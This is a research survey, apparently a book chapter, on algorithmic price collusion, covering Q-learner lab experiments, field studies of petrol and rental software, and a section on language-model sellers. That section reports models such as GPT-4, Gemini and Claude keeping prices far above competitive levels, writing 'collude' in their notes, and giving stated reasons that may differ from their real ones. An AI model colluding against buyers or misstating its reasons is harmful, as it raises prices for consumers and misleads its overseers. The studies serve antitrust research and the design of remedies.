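Among two-seller programs, the 100 that scored best on Werner's criterion had all learned exactly this strategy. This partly answers Kühn and Tadelis's objection about coordinating without communication. Two firms that selected their software as Werner did would get matching strategies, and since the program opens with the price it settled on in training, both would charge 4 from the first round. But they would need a good simulation of their market, and less selective firms would often get a different strategy, since only 39 per cent of programs trained with the same settings learned any version of win-stay lose-shift.

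Three-seller programs varied much more. Of the best 100 programs, 37 had learned a version of win-stay lose-shift, and 53 punished price cuts for longer. Most of these longer punishments followed a pattern that no other program in the group shared, so they would probably fail to work as intended against a new rival. At the selected program's settings, 38 per cent of three-seller programs had learned no punishment at all.

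With three sellers, one round of punishment is also too mild to deter undercutting. A seller that undercuts earns 180 points in that round and 20 in the next, compared with 80 in each round for staying at 4. Someone facing two of the selected programs can therefore charge 3, join them at 1 in the next round, and charge 3 again when they return to 4. This earns an average of 100 points a round, while the two programs get 10 each, less than under competition. Against a single program, the same strategy earns an average of 105, less than the 120 from cooperating.

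Werner estimated how people played against the programs in the last game.

| Person's strategy | Against one program | Against two programs |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 61% | 48% |
| Alternate between 3 and 1 | 29% | 29% |
| Always charge 1 | 10% | 22% |

People tried to exploit the programs as often when it lost them money as when it made them money. Many of those facing two programs never found the best reply, and some moved between 1, 2 and 3 with no clear pattern.

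Two people facing one program had a harder task. The program returned to a price of 4 only after all three sellers had charged 1, and it stayed at 4 only if both people also charged 4 in that round. They couldn't talk, so each had to guess when the other would charge 4. A few groups coordinated on 4, but most ended up at the competitive price.

Werner also paired single participants with two more sophisticated programs, which punished for longer and could not be exploited. Cooperating at a price of 4 was now the best reply, yet prices were lower in all three games than with win-stay lose-shift. For people to cooperate with a program, its strategy has to be simple enough to work out within a few rounds, and the programs' training did not reward this.

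### A seller that plays tit-for-tat

An earlier experiment with two people and one program found the opposite effect. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, gave three sellers a choice of two prices, 100 and 60. If all three charge the high price, each earns 800 points. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1,440 points, and if all three do, each earns 480. The program did not learn. It charged the high price in the first round, and in each later round the probability that it charged the high price equaled the share of its two rivals that had done so in the previous round.

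The economists also varied what the 309 participants knew. Some learned from the instructions whether their market contained a program, while others learned only that there was a 50 per cent chance of one. The table shows how often sellers charged the high price in rounds 6 to 19 of the third and last game.

| | Three people | Two people and the program |
|---|---|---|
| Participants unsure about a program | 22% | 51% |
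| Participants told | 28% | 38% |

The program's effect was significant among people who were unsure and in the two conditions combined, but not among those who had been told. It also took time to appear. In the first game, markets with the program had slightly fewer high prices than markets without it.

Tit-for-tat encourages high prices more than people do. When one rival had charged the high price and the other the low one, the program charged the high price half the time, while people did so 26 per cent of the time. People who had undercut two rivals charging the high price returned to that price in 29 per cent of cases, whereas the program would always have done so.

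The program's leniency makes undercutting slightly more attractive. Normann and Sternberg calculate that two people playing grim trigger beside it need a discount factor of at least 0.69, compared with 0.67 for three people playing grim trigger. But they also account for the fear of charging the high price alone and earning nothing. A program that is sure to start with the high price reduces that fear, and they think this outweighs the weaker punishment.

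The algorithms' strategies may explain why the two experiments disagree. One person can get a tit-for-tat program to return to the high price half the time, but can't do this with win-stay lose-shift unless the other person joins in at the right moment. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strategy, though, because Werner's sellers also had six prices to choose from instead of two.

Participants did not attribute the higher prices to the program. At the end, those who were unsure whether a program had been present estimated the probability that it had. The average estimate was 58 per cent in markets without a program and 46 per cent in markets with one. People who had seen more failed attempts at cooperation were more likely to suspect a program.

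The program's owner did worse than its rivals because the program sometimes kept charging the high price when a rival undercut it. All the sellers benefit from having such a program in the market, so each would rather a competitor installed it. The incentive to adopt a program is also weak in Werner's two-seller market, where a single program barely changed the price and the large gain came only when both firms had one.

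### Who cooperates more in the prisoner's dilemma

In Werner's market, two programs were far better at colluding than two people, but Kasberger and colleagues found that people usually cooperate more than programs do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their game, players earn 25 each if both defect. A player who defects alone earns 50 and leaves the other with 12. If both cooperate, each earns 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. Combining these three payoffs with four discount factors from 0.50 to 0.95 gives twelve versions of the game. The economists combined earlier laboratory data with data from 240 new participants, and trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners on each version.

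When the programs had learning settings like those in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment, people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. The gap was widest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated in 60 per cent of rounds and the programs in less than 1 per cent.

The result depends on how much the programs explore. In the standard setting, a program visits each entry in its table about 20 times through random exploration alone. The table below shows the results at δ = 0.95 when Kasberger and colleagues raised this number to 1,000.

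| Reward for mutual cooperation | People | Programs, 20 visits | Programs, 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 40 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 48 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

The middle row is the closest match to Werner's two-seller market, since the discount factor is the same and grim trigger works in both at discount factors above 0.40. Werner's two-seller programs also explored very thoroughly, since exploration takes about 69 million rounds to halve at their settings. In both experiments, programs seem to collude well in this kind of game once they have explored enough. People seem to have more trouble when they must settle on one of six prices instead of one of two.

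More exploration made cooperation much rarer when the reward was 32, possibly in part because highly exploratory programs cooperate mainly through win-stay lose-shift. At this reward, a player who defects against that strategy earns 50 and then 25, more than the 32 and 32 from cooperating, so the punishment doesn't deter defection. These payoffs rule out win-stay lose-shift as an equilibrium, although Kasberger and colleagues describe it as one in this version. Grim trigger, which people do use, would deter defection here.

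People and programs used different strategies even where both cooperated often. When δ was at least 0.90 and the reward R at least 40, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of people's strategies. Programs with standard exploration hardly ever learned grim trigger, and at δ = 0.95 and R = 48, 64 per cent of them learned lose-shift. Because two lose-shift programs cooperate only every other round, higher rewards did not bring the cooperation rate close to 100 per cent.

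Part of this contrast comes from how the programs trained. People in the laboratory change partners after each repeated game, whereas each program had kept the same partner throughout. Kasberger and colleagues also trained programs in groups of ten that changed partners. Lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy, which made the programs more like people in this respect. But they cooperated even less overall, with cooperation falling below 10 per cent except at δ = 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48.

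### Fifty-three rounds against millions

The comparison with people depends on the conditions under which they played. Werner's participants earned 11.30 euros on average, and undercutting a partner at the monopoly price gained them about 46 cents. A manager with a job at stake might think harder or fear retaliation more. The participants could also see every price, and demand never changed. Real sellers often have neither advantage, and it isn't obvious whether losing them would hamper people or programs more.

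The difference in training is a larger problem. People played 53 rounds in Werner's experiment, and their average prices include the rounds in which they were still learning, while the programs' prices were measured after training had ended. If the programs had started untrained alongside the people, they would have chosen almost at random for all 53 rounds. Two random sellers produce an average market price of about 1.53 and three about 1.04, both lower than the prices people reached in their first game.

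Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on how firms would use the software. A firm that can simulate its market accurately would install a program that is already trained, and Werner's figures would then apply. If den Boer and colleagues are right that pricing programs can learn about customers only from real customers, the firm would first lose profit during a long period of bad prices. People don't need such a period, partly because, as Kasberger and colleagues point out, they have been learning to cooperate all their lives and can guess at each other's intentions.

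Werner's mixed markets also test a single frozen strategy for each market size. A program that kept learning might stop people from exploiting it, or learn to exploit people who always cooperate. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing such a program by matching people online with two kinds of learning algorithm, one that imitates people and one that maximises profit. Both the type of opponent and its strategy affected how much people cooperated. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximising algorithm.

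In most of these experiments, the economists decided who would use a program. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) studies whether people choose to hand over their pricing, which matters because a lone adopter may gain little. The type of program also matters. In an earlier version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Unlike people and Q-learners, it did not cooperate more when the reward or the discount factor was higher.

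## Language models as sellers

A firm can set prices with a general-purpose language model instead of a program built for pricing. These models are already trained, so den Boer and colleagues' objection that pricing programs learn too slowly to matter applies much less to them.

### How a language model sets a price

A large language model takes in text and writes a continuation. A researcher can turn one into a seller with just a short script that sends it a text each round and extracts a price from the reply. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) wrote the script that most later studies adapt, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. The text sent each round instructs the model to maximise long-run profit and states the unit cost. It also includes both sellers' prices and the firm's own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with the model's notes from the previous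 round. The model replies with an explanation of its reasoning, new notes and a price.

The notes are necessary because the model retains nothing between calls. Its weights, which determine how it responds to a given text, stay the same throughout the experiment, so "learning" here means only that the text gets longer and more informative. If a round shows that few people buy at 2.50, that information is stored only as a row in the list or a line in the notes. Deleting the list and the notes would return the seller to its state in round one.

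A language model's developer has already done the slow training, on an enormous quantity of text, so the model, unlike a Q-learner, can guess from the start that higher prices reduce sales. Fish and colleagues' sellers played 300 rounds, which would take under two weeks at one price an hour, compared with 97 years for the average Q-learning session in the 2020 experiment. But no update formula describes what a language model seller does, so researchers cannot apply the proofs about Q-learners to it.

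### GPT-4 in the two-seller market

Fish and colleagues used the logit market of the 2020 experiment, where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. The sellers could not exchange messages and were not told that their rival was a program. The researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4 because it had done best in a trial with a single seller.

The economists ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In both, they asked the seller for long-run profit and encouraged it to explore. One set, which I will call the profit wording, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the volume wording, mentioned risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

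With the profit wording, GPT-4 sellers earned close to the joint monopoly profit and sometimes charged more than a monopolist would. With the volume wording, they charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, 15 per cent above the competitive price. Their average profit gives a profit gain Δ of about 55 per cent.

Those GPT-4 runs date from December 2023 and January 2024. In February 2026 the economists tested the same profit wording on GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model. The average price over 21 runs was 1.79, still well above the competitive level. If both sellers charge 1.79, Δ is about 89 per cent.

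### Do the sellers fear a price war?

The notes give some idea of why GPT-4 kept its prices up. Fish and colleagues split the sellers' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were about avoiding one, according to an automatic measure of meaning. Those 221 are only about 0.25% of all the sentences, and what GPT-4 writes in its notes may not affect the price it sets.

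The economists tested whether the content of a seller's notes affects its prices. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the seller's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039, about 9 per cent of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the old notes can't explain both results, so the content of the notes must affect the price.

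It is less clear that a rival would have started the war. In the runs with the profit wording, a seller whose rival had charged 0.10 less in the previous round charged about 0.01 less itself, and about half of any change in its own price carried over to the next round. Fish and colleagues read this as a reward-punishment scheme, but the response looks too weak to deter a price cut. On these estimates, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.93 to 1.73 would eventually lower its rival's price by only 0.04, and would earn about 0.39 a round instead of 0.34. The estimates average over the price changes that occurred, so a large, sudden cut might have provoked a stronger response. Taken at face value, though, the estimates imply that sellers were deterred by a threat their rivals would hardly have carried out, which is closer to spurious than to genuine collusion.

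Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model, and got a different result. These sellers also reacted little at first, but their prices were so persistent that, by the same arithmetic, they would eventually match almost all of a lasting price cut. Garra warns that the estimates may mostly reflect prices that had already stopped moving.

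### Who sets the high price, and who profits

Competing firms may well buy models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in the logit market, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. The models received a shortened version of the profit wording. Each of eleven line-ups played 20 runs of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The last column shows the average Δ that the same models reached in markets of their own.

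| Sellers | Average price | Δ | Δ of the same models unmixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 76% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 48% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 52% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 29% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 32% |
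| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 4% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 40% |

Δ can be low even when buyers face high prices. The four GPT sellers mostly drifted to prices around 3, where they lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have at competitive prices. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, prices settled at exactly 3.00 and each firm made less than half the competitive profit, while the sellers' notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium.

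Lee traces the differences to how each model starts and when it stops changing its price. Gemini opened at 3.00 every time and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices over about 30 rounds, then almost stopped changing them. Because Gemini starts and stops highest, markets with two Gemini sellers tend to settle at high prices. Asker and colleagues' memoryless programs behaved somewhat similarly, since they too searched from optimistic starting points and stopped at a high price.

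Punishment has little to do with the high prices. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude responded to about half of all new undercuts by cutting their own prices, and after that to about one in five. DeepSeek benefited from this. In the market it shared with Gemini, it charged 1.79 while Gemini charged 1.85, and it reached a Δ of 87 per cent compared with Gemini's 59 per cent. DeepSeek earned the most across the six pairings, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee says the order was the same with one seller of each kind, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek in that market.

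So the seller that keeps the price high can be the one that gains least from it. Fish and colleagues found the same result when both sellers used the same model but had different instructions. The seller with the profit wording charged more but earned less than the seller with the volume wording. In such a case, a court that identified the firm that raised the price would not have identified the firm that gained most from it.

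### Patience, data and the number of sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers' aims and information instead. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and included the discount factor in the model's instructions. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if all prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

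Two patient sellers (δ = 0.95) settled at an average price of 1.80, while two impatient sellers, which gave no weight to future rounds (δ = 0), settled at 1.47, the competitive price. When a patient seller faced an impatient one, the average was 1.62. When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, it was 1.58. Replacing one seller with a smaller model of 14 billion parameters left the price nearly the same, at 1.78, but it took more than twice as long to settle.

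Fish and colleagues had found that telling GPT-4 that earlier profit is preferable to later profit did not change the average price, which was 1.69 either way. The two results are compatible, because a seller with a δ of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit but is still far too patient for a price cut to be worthwhile.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion fades as sellers are added. With three sellers, prices are 36 per cent above the competitive price for two sellers, compared with 11 per cent for four and 3 per cent for five. But the competitive price falls when there are more sellers, so each figure should be measured against the competitive price for that number of sellers, which can be calculated from the demand formula.

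| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Increase over competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price, and four raised the price by about as much as two did. Collusion weakens with more than three sellers, but five still charged well above the competitive price. The figure of 1.51 is only the lowest of their five prices in the final round. In Huck and colleagues' experiments with people, groups of four or five never colluded.

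Keppo and colleagues then repeated the main conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs each. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, and a patient and an impatient one charged 2.00. They conclude that the difference in patience again weakened collusion. It did lower the price, but 2.31 is far above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, only about 36% of potential buyers would buy at 2.31, so each seller would earn 0.24 a round. At 2.00 each would earn 0.33, which is much closer to the profit of a well-run cartel.

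### Do mixed markets charge less?

Keppo and colleagues say that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. Lee finds no general effect: Δ averaged 31 per cent in the mixed markets and 40 per cent in the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Lee also describes a study of firms that choose quantities, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as matched pairs.

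Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Lee compares a mixed market with the average of what its models do on their own, while Keppo and colleagues compare theirs with their most collusive pair. Their patient pair charged 1.80 and their impatient pair 1.47, which averages 1.64, and the mixed pair charged 1.62. This is about what we would expect if each seller kept its own tendency, so the difference between the sellers explains very little. With GPT-5-mini, the midpoint is 1.68, and the mixed pair charged well above it.

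The two studies also vary different things across sellers. Keppo and colleagues used the same model for every seller but varied the goals or the data, and either change gave a seller less reason or less ability to collude. Lee gave different models the same goal and data, and the outcome depended on which models were combined. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than markets using just one of those models, and even that statistical evidence is modest after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

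A third kind of mixture pairs a language model with a Q-learner. Keppo and colleagues found that such pairs never settled, and that the lowest price in the final round was only 2 per cent above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8 per cent if it had not. They suggest that a Q-learner cannot interpret the other seller's attempts to cooperate. A simpler explanation may be the Q-learner's training. The 2020 experiment showed that Q-learners trained with one partner also do badly with a Q-learner they did not train with. And with its reported exploration setting, the Q-learner in this study would have tried only about 250 random prices during training, compared with 250,000 in 2020.

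### What the seller gets to see

The same model can collude or compete depending on how a firm connects it to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of seller. The first, like Fish and colleagues' seller, reads the full record, including its rival's prices, and sets a price every round. Two sellers of this kind kept prices high even where the cheaper one takes the whole market. The second kind reads a summary of its own results and does not see its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it sets the probabilities that a script uses to draw prices. Two sellers of this kind ended up near the competitive price. Buyers kept 15 per cent of the available surplus with the first kind of seller and 95 per cent with the second.

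The researchers made the changes one at a time in the logit market, with five runs each, to find out which mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a price made no difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase, as did summarising the record, and doing both reduced it further.

A firm might want the second kind of seller even though it doesn't collude with its own kind. Against four standard learning programs, it earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two firms' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. Prices were high again when one seller of each type competed and the second repriced every round. In one run where both could see the other's price, the first seller charged the highest allowed price, and the second matched it or went one step below and earned 66 per cent of the profit. When the second couldn't see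 the first seller's price, prices moved in cycles, with a lower average that was still far above the competitive level. Each of these mixed markets ran only once, so the results only show what can happen.

Firms may also let software write the instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two sellers shared one set of guidance, which another language model rewrote three times after reading the records of their markets. Total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to its share of the monopoly profit (p = 0.03). The new guidance was to keep a stable relative discount and avoid ties, and it also worked in markets that the rewriting model had not seen. Because one model read both firms' records and advised both, the arrangement is more like a shared pricing vendor than two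 firms that each improve their own software.

### Recall, wording and stated reasons

Most of these experiments reuse the costs and demand that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, and the models may have been trained on that paper or others like it. It seems unlikely that they simply recalled the answer, because Gemini's 3.00, Claude's 2.50 and GPT-5-mini's 2.31 are not prices that any economist would recommend for these markets, and Fish and colleagues multiplied all the money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 to vary the units. It is harder to rule out that the models learned a general lesson, such as that price wars ruin everyone. In Lee's experiment, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek used some form of the word "collude" in 21 to 34 per cent of their notes.

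Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm buyers regardless of how the model learned to charge them, and Fish and colleagues warn that adding more antitrust cases to the training data could strengthen this tendency. Neither point shows whether a model that recognises a textbook duopoly would set prices the same way in a shop with 4,000 products and a clearance sale.

The instructions are a more serious worry, because a seller told not to undermine profitability might reasonably take this as advice against price cuts. GPT-4 priced above the competitive level even with the volume wording, so the advice can't fully explain its high prices. But for Garra's DeepSeek sellers, changing one sentence from the profit wording to the volume wording lowered the average price from a collusive 1.73 to 1.40, which is below the competitive price. A model's stated reasons may also not be its real ones,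 so its notes are good evidence only where changing them changes the price, as in Fish and colleagues' trials.

### Remedies tried on these sellers

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, the prices of two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. By the demand formula, each seller would then earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would keep the instruction voluntarily. The instruction may also fail in other settings. According to Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-5-mini, and found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the instructions did not.

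Garra compared three remedies with the profit wording, in seven runs each. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.58. A penalty that grew with past overcharging lowered it to 1.51, close to the competitive price of 1.47. The sellers did not know about the penalty and saw only that high prices earned them less. A regulator would need to know the competitive and monopoly prices to set such a penalty. Adding a third seller that priced at random around 1.47 lowered the price most, to 1.33. This is below the new competitive benchmark of 1.38, but part of the drop comes simply from having another competitor.

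Regulators could also examine the whole system, as Bichler and colleagues recommend, including the data it receives and how often it reprices, because the model and its instructions alone do not determine the outcome. A seller that outputs probabilities would supply one of the records that a regret audit needs. Asking the model whether it will collude cannot replace this examination. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a shopkeeper into collusion, it answered that it would not. A shopkeeper who believed that answer could have installed the same kind of seller that had charged near-monopoly prices in the researchers' experiment.

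## Evidence from markets that use pricing software

A researcher who simulates a market can read each seller's program and force it to cut its price, but economists who study real markets usually see only the prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes three obstacles to studying pricing software in real markets. First, firms seldom disclose that they use it. Second, the firms that buy it may differ from the rest. For example, a petrol station with an ambitious new manager might install software and raise its margins in the same month, even if the software had no effect. Third, software that does raise prices may do so by forecasting demand better, without any collusion.

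Sellers without competitors help with the last problem. Better forecasts should benefit them too, but they have nobody to collude with.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. Apps show the prices to drivers, and rival stations' software can read them too. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first empirical study of how pricing software affects competition.

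Software that learns from data became widely available to German stations in 2017, but no public list shows who bought it. The economists therefore looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each aspect, they found the week in which it changed most sharply. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

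To separate the effect of the software from that of an ambitious manager, the economists used the adoption rate across the station's brand. A brand's headquarters can pay for software or train staff, so a station is more likely to adopt if many others of its brand do. They estimated the effect only from differences in adoption that the brand's rate could predict, which largely removes the influence of any one manager. The estimate would still be biased if a brand changed its pricing policy in some other way when it introduced the software.

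Adopting pricing software raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and they then rose by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. Better forecasting cannot easily explain this pattern, because it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors and at stations that adopted alone.

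These figures come from Clark and Ershov's summary of the version accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy* and differ from those in the 2021 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues.

| | 2021 working paper | Accepted version |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing habits examined | Three | Four |
| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in margins | 9% | 15% |
| Rise in margins where all stations adopted | 38% (two-station markets) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

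In the 2020 version of Assad's paper, the estimated rise in margins was 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software. The estimates evidently depend on how the economists identify adopters, but in every version margins rose only where all the stations had adopted it. In the 2021 version, prices in those markets rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

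In the 2021 version, margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. From then on, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The station with the higher price also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs gradually learned that undercutting doesn't pay.

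The delay suggests learning, though not the kind in the 2020 simulations, where Q-learners needed 850,000 rounds on average. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes only about 3,650 changes in a year. Commercial programs train on past prices and sales before they set any prices, so they have less to learn once in use. The delay could also have a simpler cause, such as owners taking months to trust the software with their prices.

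The data also don't show whether competing stations bought the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. Two competing stations that both adopted pricing software may therefore have been clients of the same company. If so, their higher margins might not show that separate programs learned to collude. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which stations use which software.

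*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) has this information for individual Swedish stations from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful used AI. They changed prices far more often than before, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. These results are consistent with those from Germany, where a lone adopter gained nothing, because with so few adopters in Sweden, most AI stations probably faced rivals without AI.

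Friberg's other findings complicate the German study more. Three of Sweden's four major chains used software that follows fixed rules, and in markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. Assad and colleagues identified AI partly by frequent price changes and fast responses, so some of their adopters may have installed software that doesn't learn.

### Repricing rules on Amazon

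Pricing software that follows fixed rules can keep prices up without learning. Many online sellers use repricing software with a rule such as "charge slightly less than the cheapest rival". Leon Musolff studied such software on Amazon, where some rules also reset the price to a higher level from time to time. Lee describes the patterns Musolff documented as consistent with tacit collusion.

A reset can raise the average price. In a made-up example, two sellers' programs take turns undercutting each other by 10 cents every 15 minutes, down to a floor of $15. Without resets, both prices would stay at the floor. If one program resets its price to $20 at midnight, the other raises its price to $19.90, and the two take about twelve and a half hours to return to $15. The average price over the day is then about $16.30.

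The seller that resets its price loses little, because few people shop at midnight and its rival follows within minutes. The rival follows only because its program's rule ties its price to the other seller's. The resulting prices resemble the cycles in Klein's simulations, but here the sellers chose the rules themselves. Neither program punishes the other, since each undercuts a high price as readily as a low one.

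### Sellers with different pricing speeds

Prices can also rise because one seller reprices faster than another. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected high-frequency price data from online retailers, including sellers of medicines. Some retailers could change prices more often than others and respond to rivals automatically, and they built a model around this difference.

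In the linear market that Wu and Zeevi simulated, both firms charge 1.56 under competition. Suppose one firm can change its price once a week and the other once an hour. The slow firm knows that the fast firm will soon respond with its most profitable price, and that this price will be higher if the slow firm charges more. The slow firm therefore charges 1.63, and the fast firm charges 1.58. Both earn more than under competition, and the fast firm gains more.

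The increase is much larger if the fast firm commits to a rule. Suppose its software always charges 3 per cent less than the slow firm. The slow firm would now win few customers from its rival by cutting its price, so it does best to charge 2.04. The fast firm then charges 1.98. The slow firm earns 2.55 a round and the fast firm 2.65, compared with 2.44 each under competition and 2.60 each at the joint monopoly price.

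Brown and MacKay call such outcomes competitive because the firms' choices depend only on current conditions, so no firm can punish another for past cheating. In their model, simple algorithms can also widen price differences between sellers and make mergers raise prices further.

If this were the main mechanism in the German petrol market, margins should have risen when only one of two stations bought faster software, but Assad and colleagues found no such rise. This is limited evidence against the mechanism, because when the fast firm in the example chose its best price each hour, prices rose by only about 1 and 4 per cent, which a study of petrol stations could easily miss.

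### When competitors buy the same software

A vendor that serves several competitors can align their prices in two ways. It may give them all the same demand forecast, so that they raise prices together when the forecast is high. Or its software may take account of how one client's price affects the others' profits. For example, a landlord who raises the rent loses some tenants to the building across the street, but software that maximises the two buildings' joint profit includes the rent those tenants pay there.

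American landlords have used pricing software since about 2005. RealPage's YieldStar and its competitor LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017, both recommended rents for individual apartments. According to RealPage's explanation, reproduced in Calder-Wang and Kim's February 2026 slides, the software first uses a building's own data to determine whether a rent should rise or fall, then uses pooled, anonymised rents from many sources to calculate how far to move it.

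Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to distinguish better forecasting from coordination. They used industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which management companies used which software, then combined this with data on rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software.

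If pricing software only helps landlords respond faster to the market, it should lower rents in a recession, while coordination should not. From 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings without it and filled more apartments. In the recovery from 2014 to 2016, they charged more and filled fewer. The software evidently did help landlords follow the market, which benefited tenants in the recession.

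Coordination should become more profitable as more buildings in a neighbourhood use the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords using the software charged higher rents and had more empty apartments where more of their neighbours also used it. If the software had only helped landlords respond faster, rents and occupancy would have moved in the same direction. But higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also explain this pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a test that accounts for costs.

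The economists first estimated demand in ten cities. If a typical building raises its rent by 1 per cent, it loses about 3.3 per cent of its tenants. If all the professionally managed buildings in the data raise their rents by 1 per cent together, they lose only about 1.3 per cent. Landlords who coordinated would therefore choose higher markups than landlords who competed. The economists calculated the markup implied by each assumption, competition or coordination, and subtracted it from the actual rent to estimate the landlord's cost. They then checked which set of estimates looked more like real costs. For example, how closely nearby apartments resemble a building's own should affect its markup but not its costs.

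For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar's clients and among LRO's clients. The test was inconclusive on whether clients of one program coordinated with clients of the other. That comparison is the closest the rental data come to testing whether separate programs learn to collude.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent of an apartment priced by the software in 2019. For about 4.2 million such apartments, that comes to roughly $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, though the paper's annual figure is $1.5 billion. The increase would be $53 a month per apartment if all of RealPage's clients, including those using LRO, maximised their joint profit, but the test did not establish that they did.

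The White House's *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024) puts the cost higher, at $70 a month, or 4 per cent. It uses 2023 data and relies partly on Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier work. Because it assumes that rents reflect coordination, it estimates how much coordination would cost but adds no evidence that coordination took place.

### How large is the effect on rents?

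Doane, Froeb and colleagues, two of whom have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases, argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that the effect is small and that the software may even lower rents. They put Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate at about 1.5 per cent of rent, far below a typical cartel's overcharge, and attribute the small effect to the shortage of empty apartments. Average occupancy was 94.3 per cent in February 2026. A landlord whose rivals are nearly full can raise the rent without losing many tenants to them, so coordination adds little.

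They contrast this change in price with a change in margin, the 28 per cent rise that the early version of the study found for German petrol. German petrol cost more than a euro a litre, so even an increase of 4 cents was less than 4 per cent of the price. When both are measured as changes in price, the two effects are much closer.

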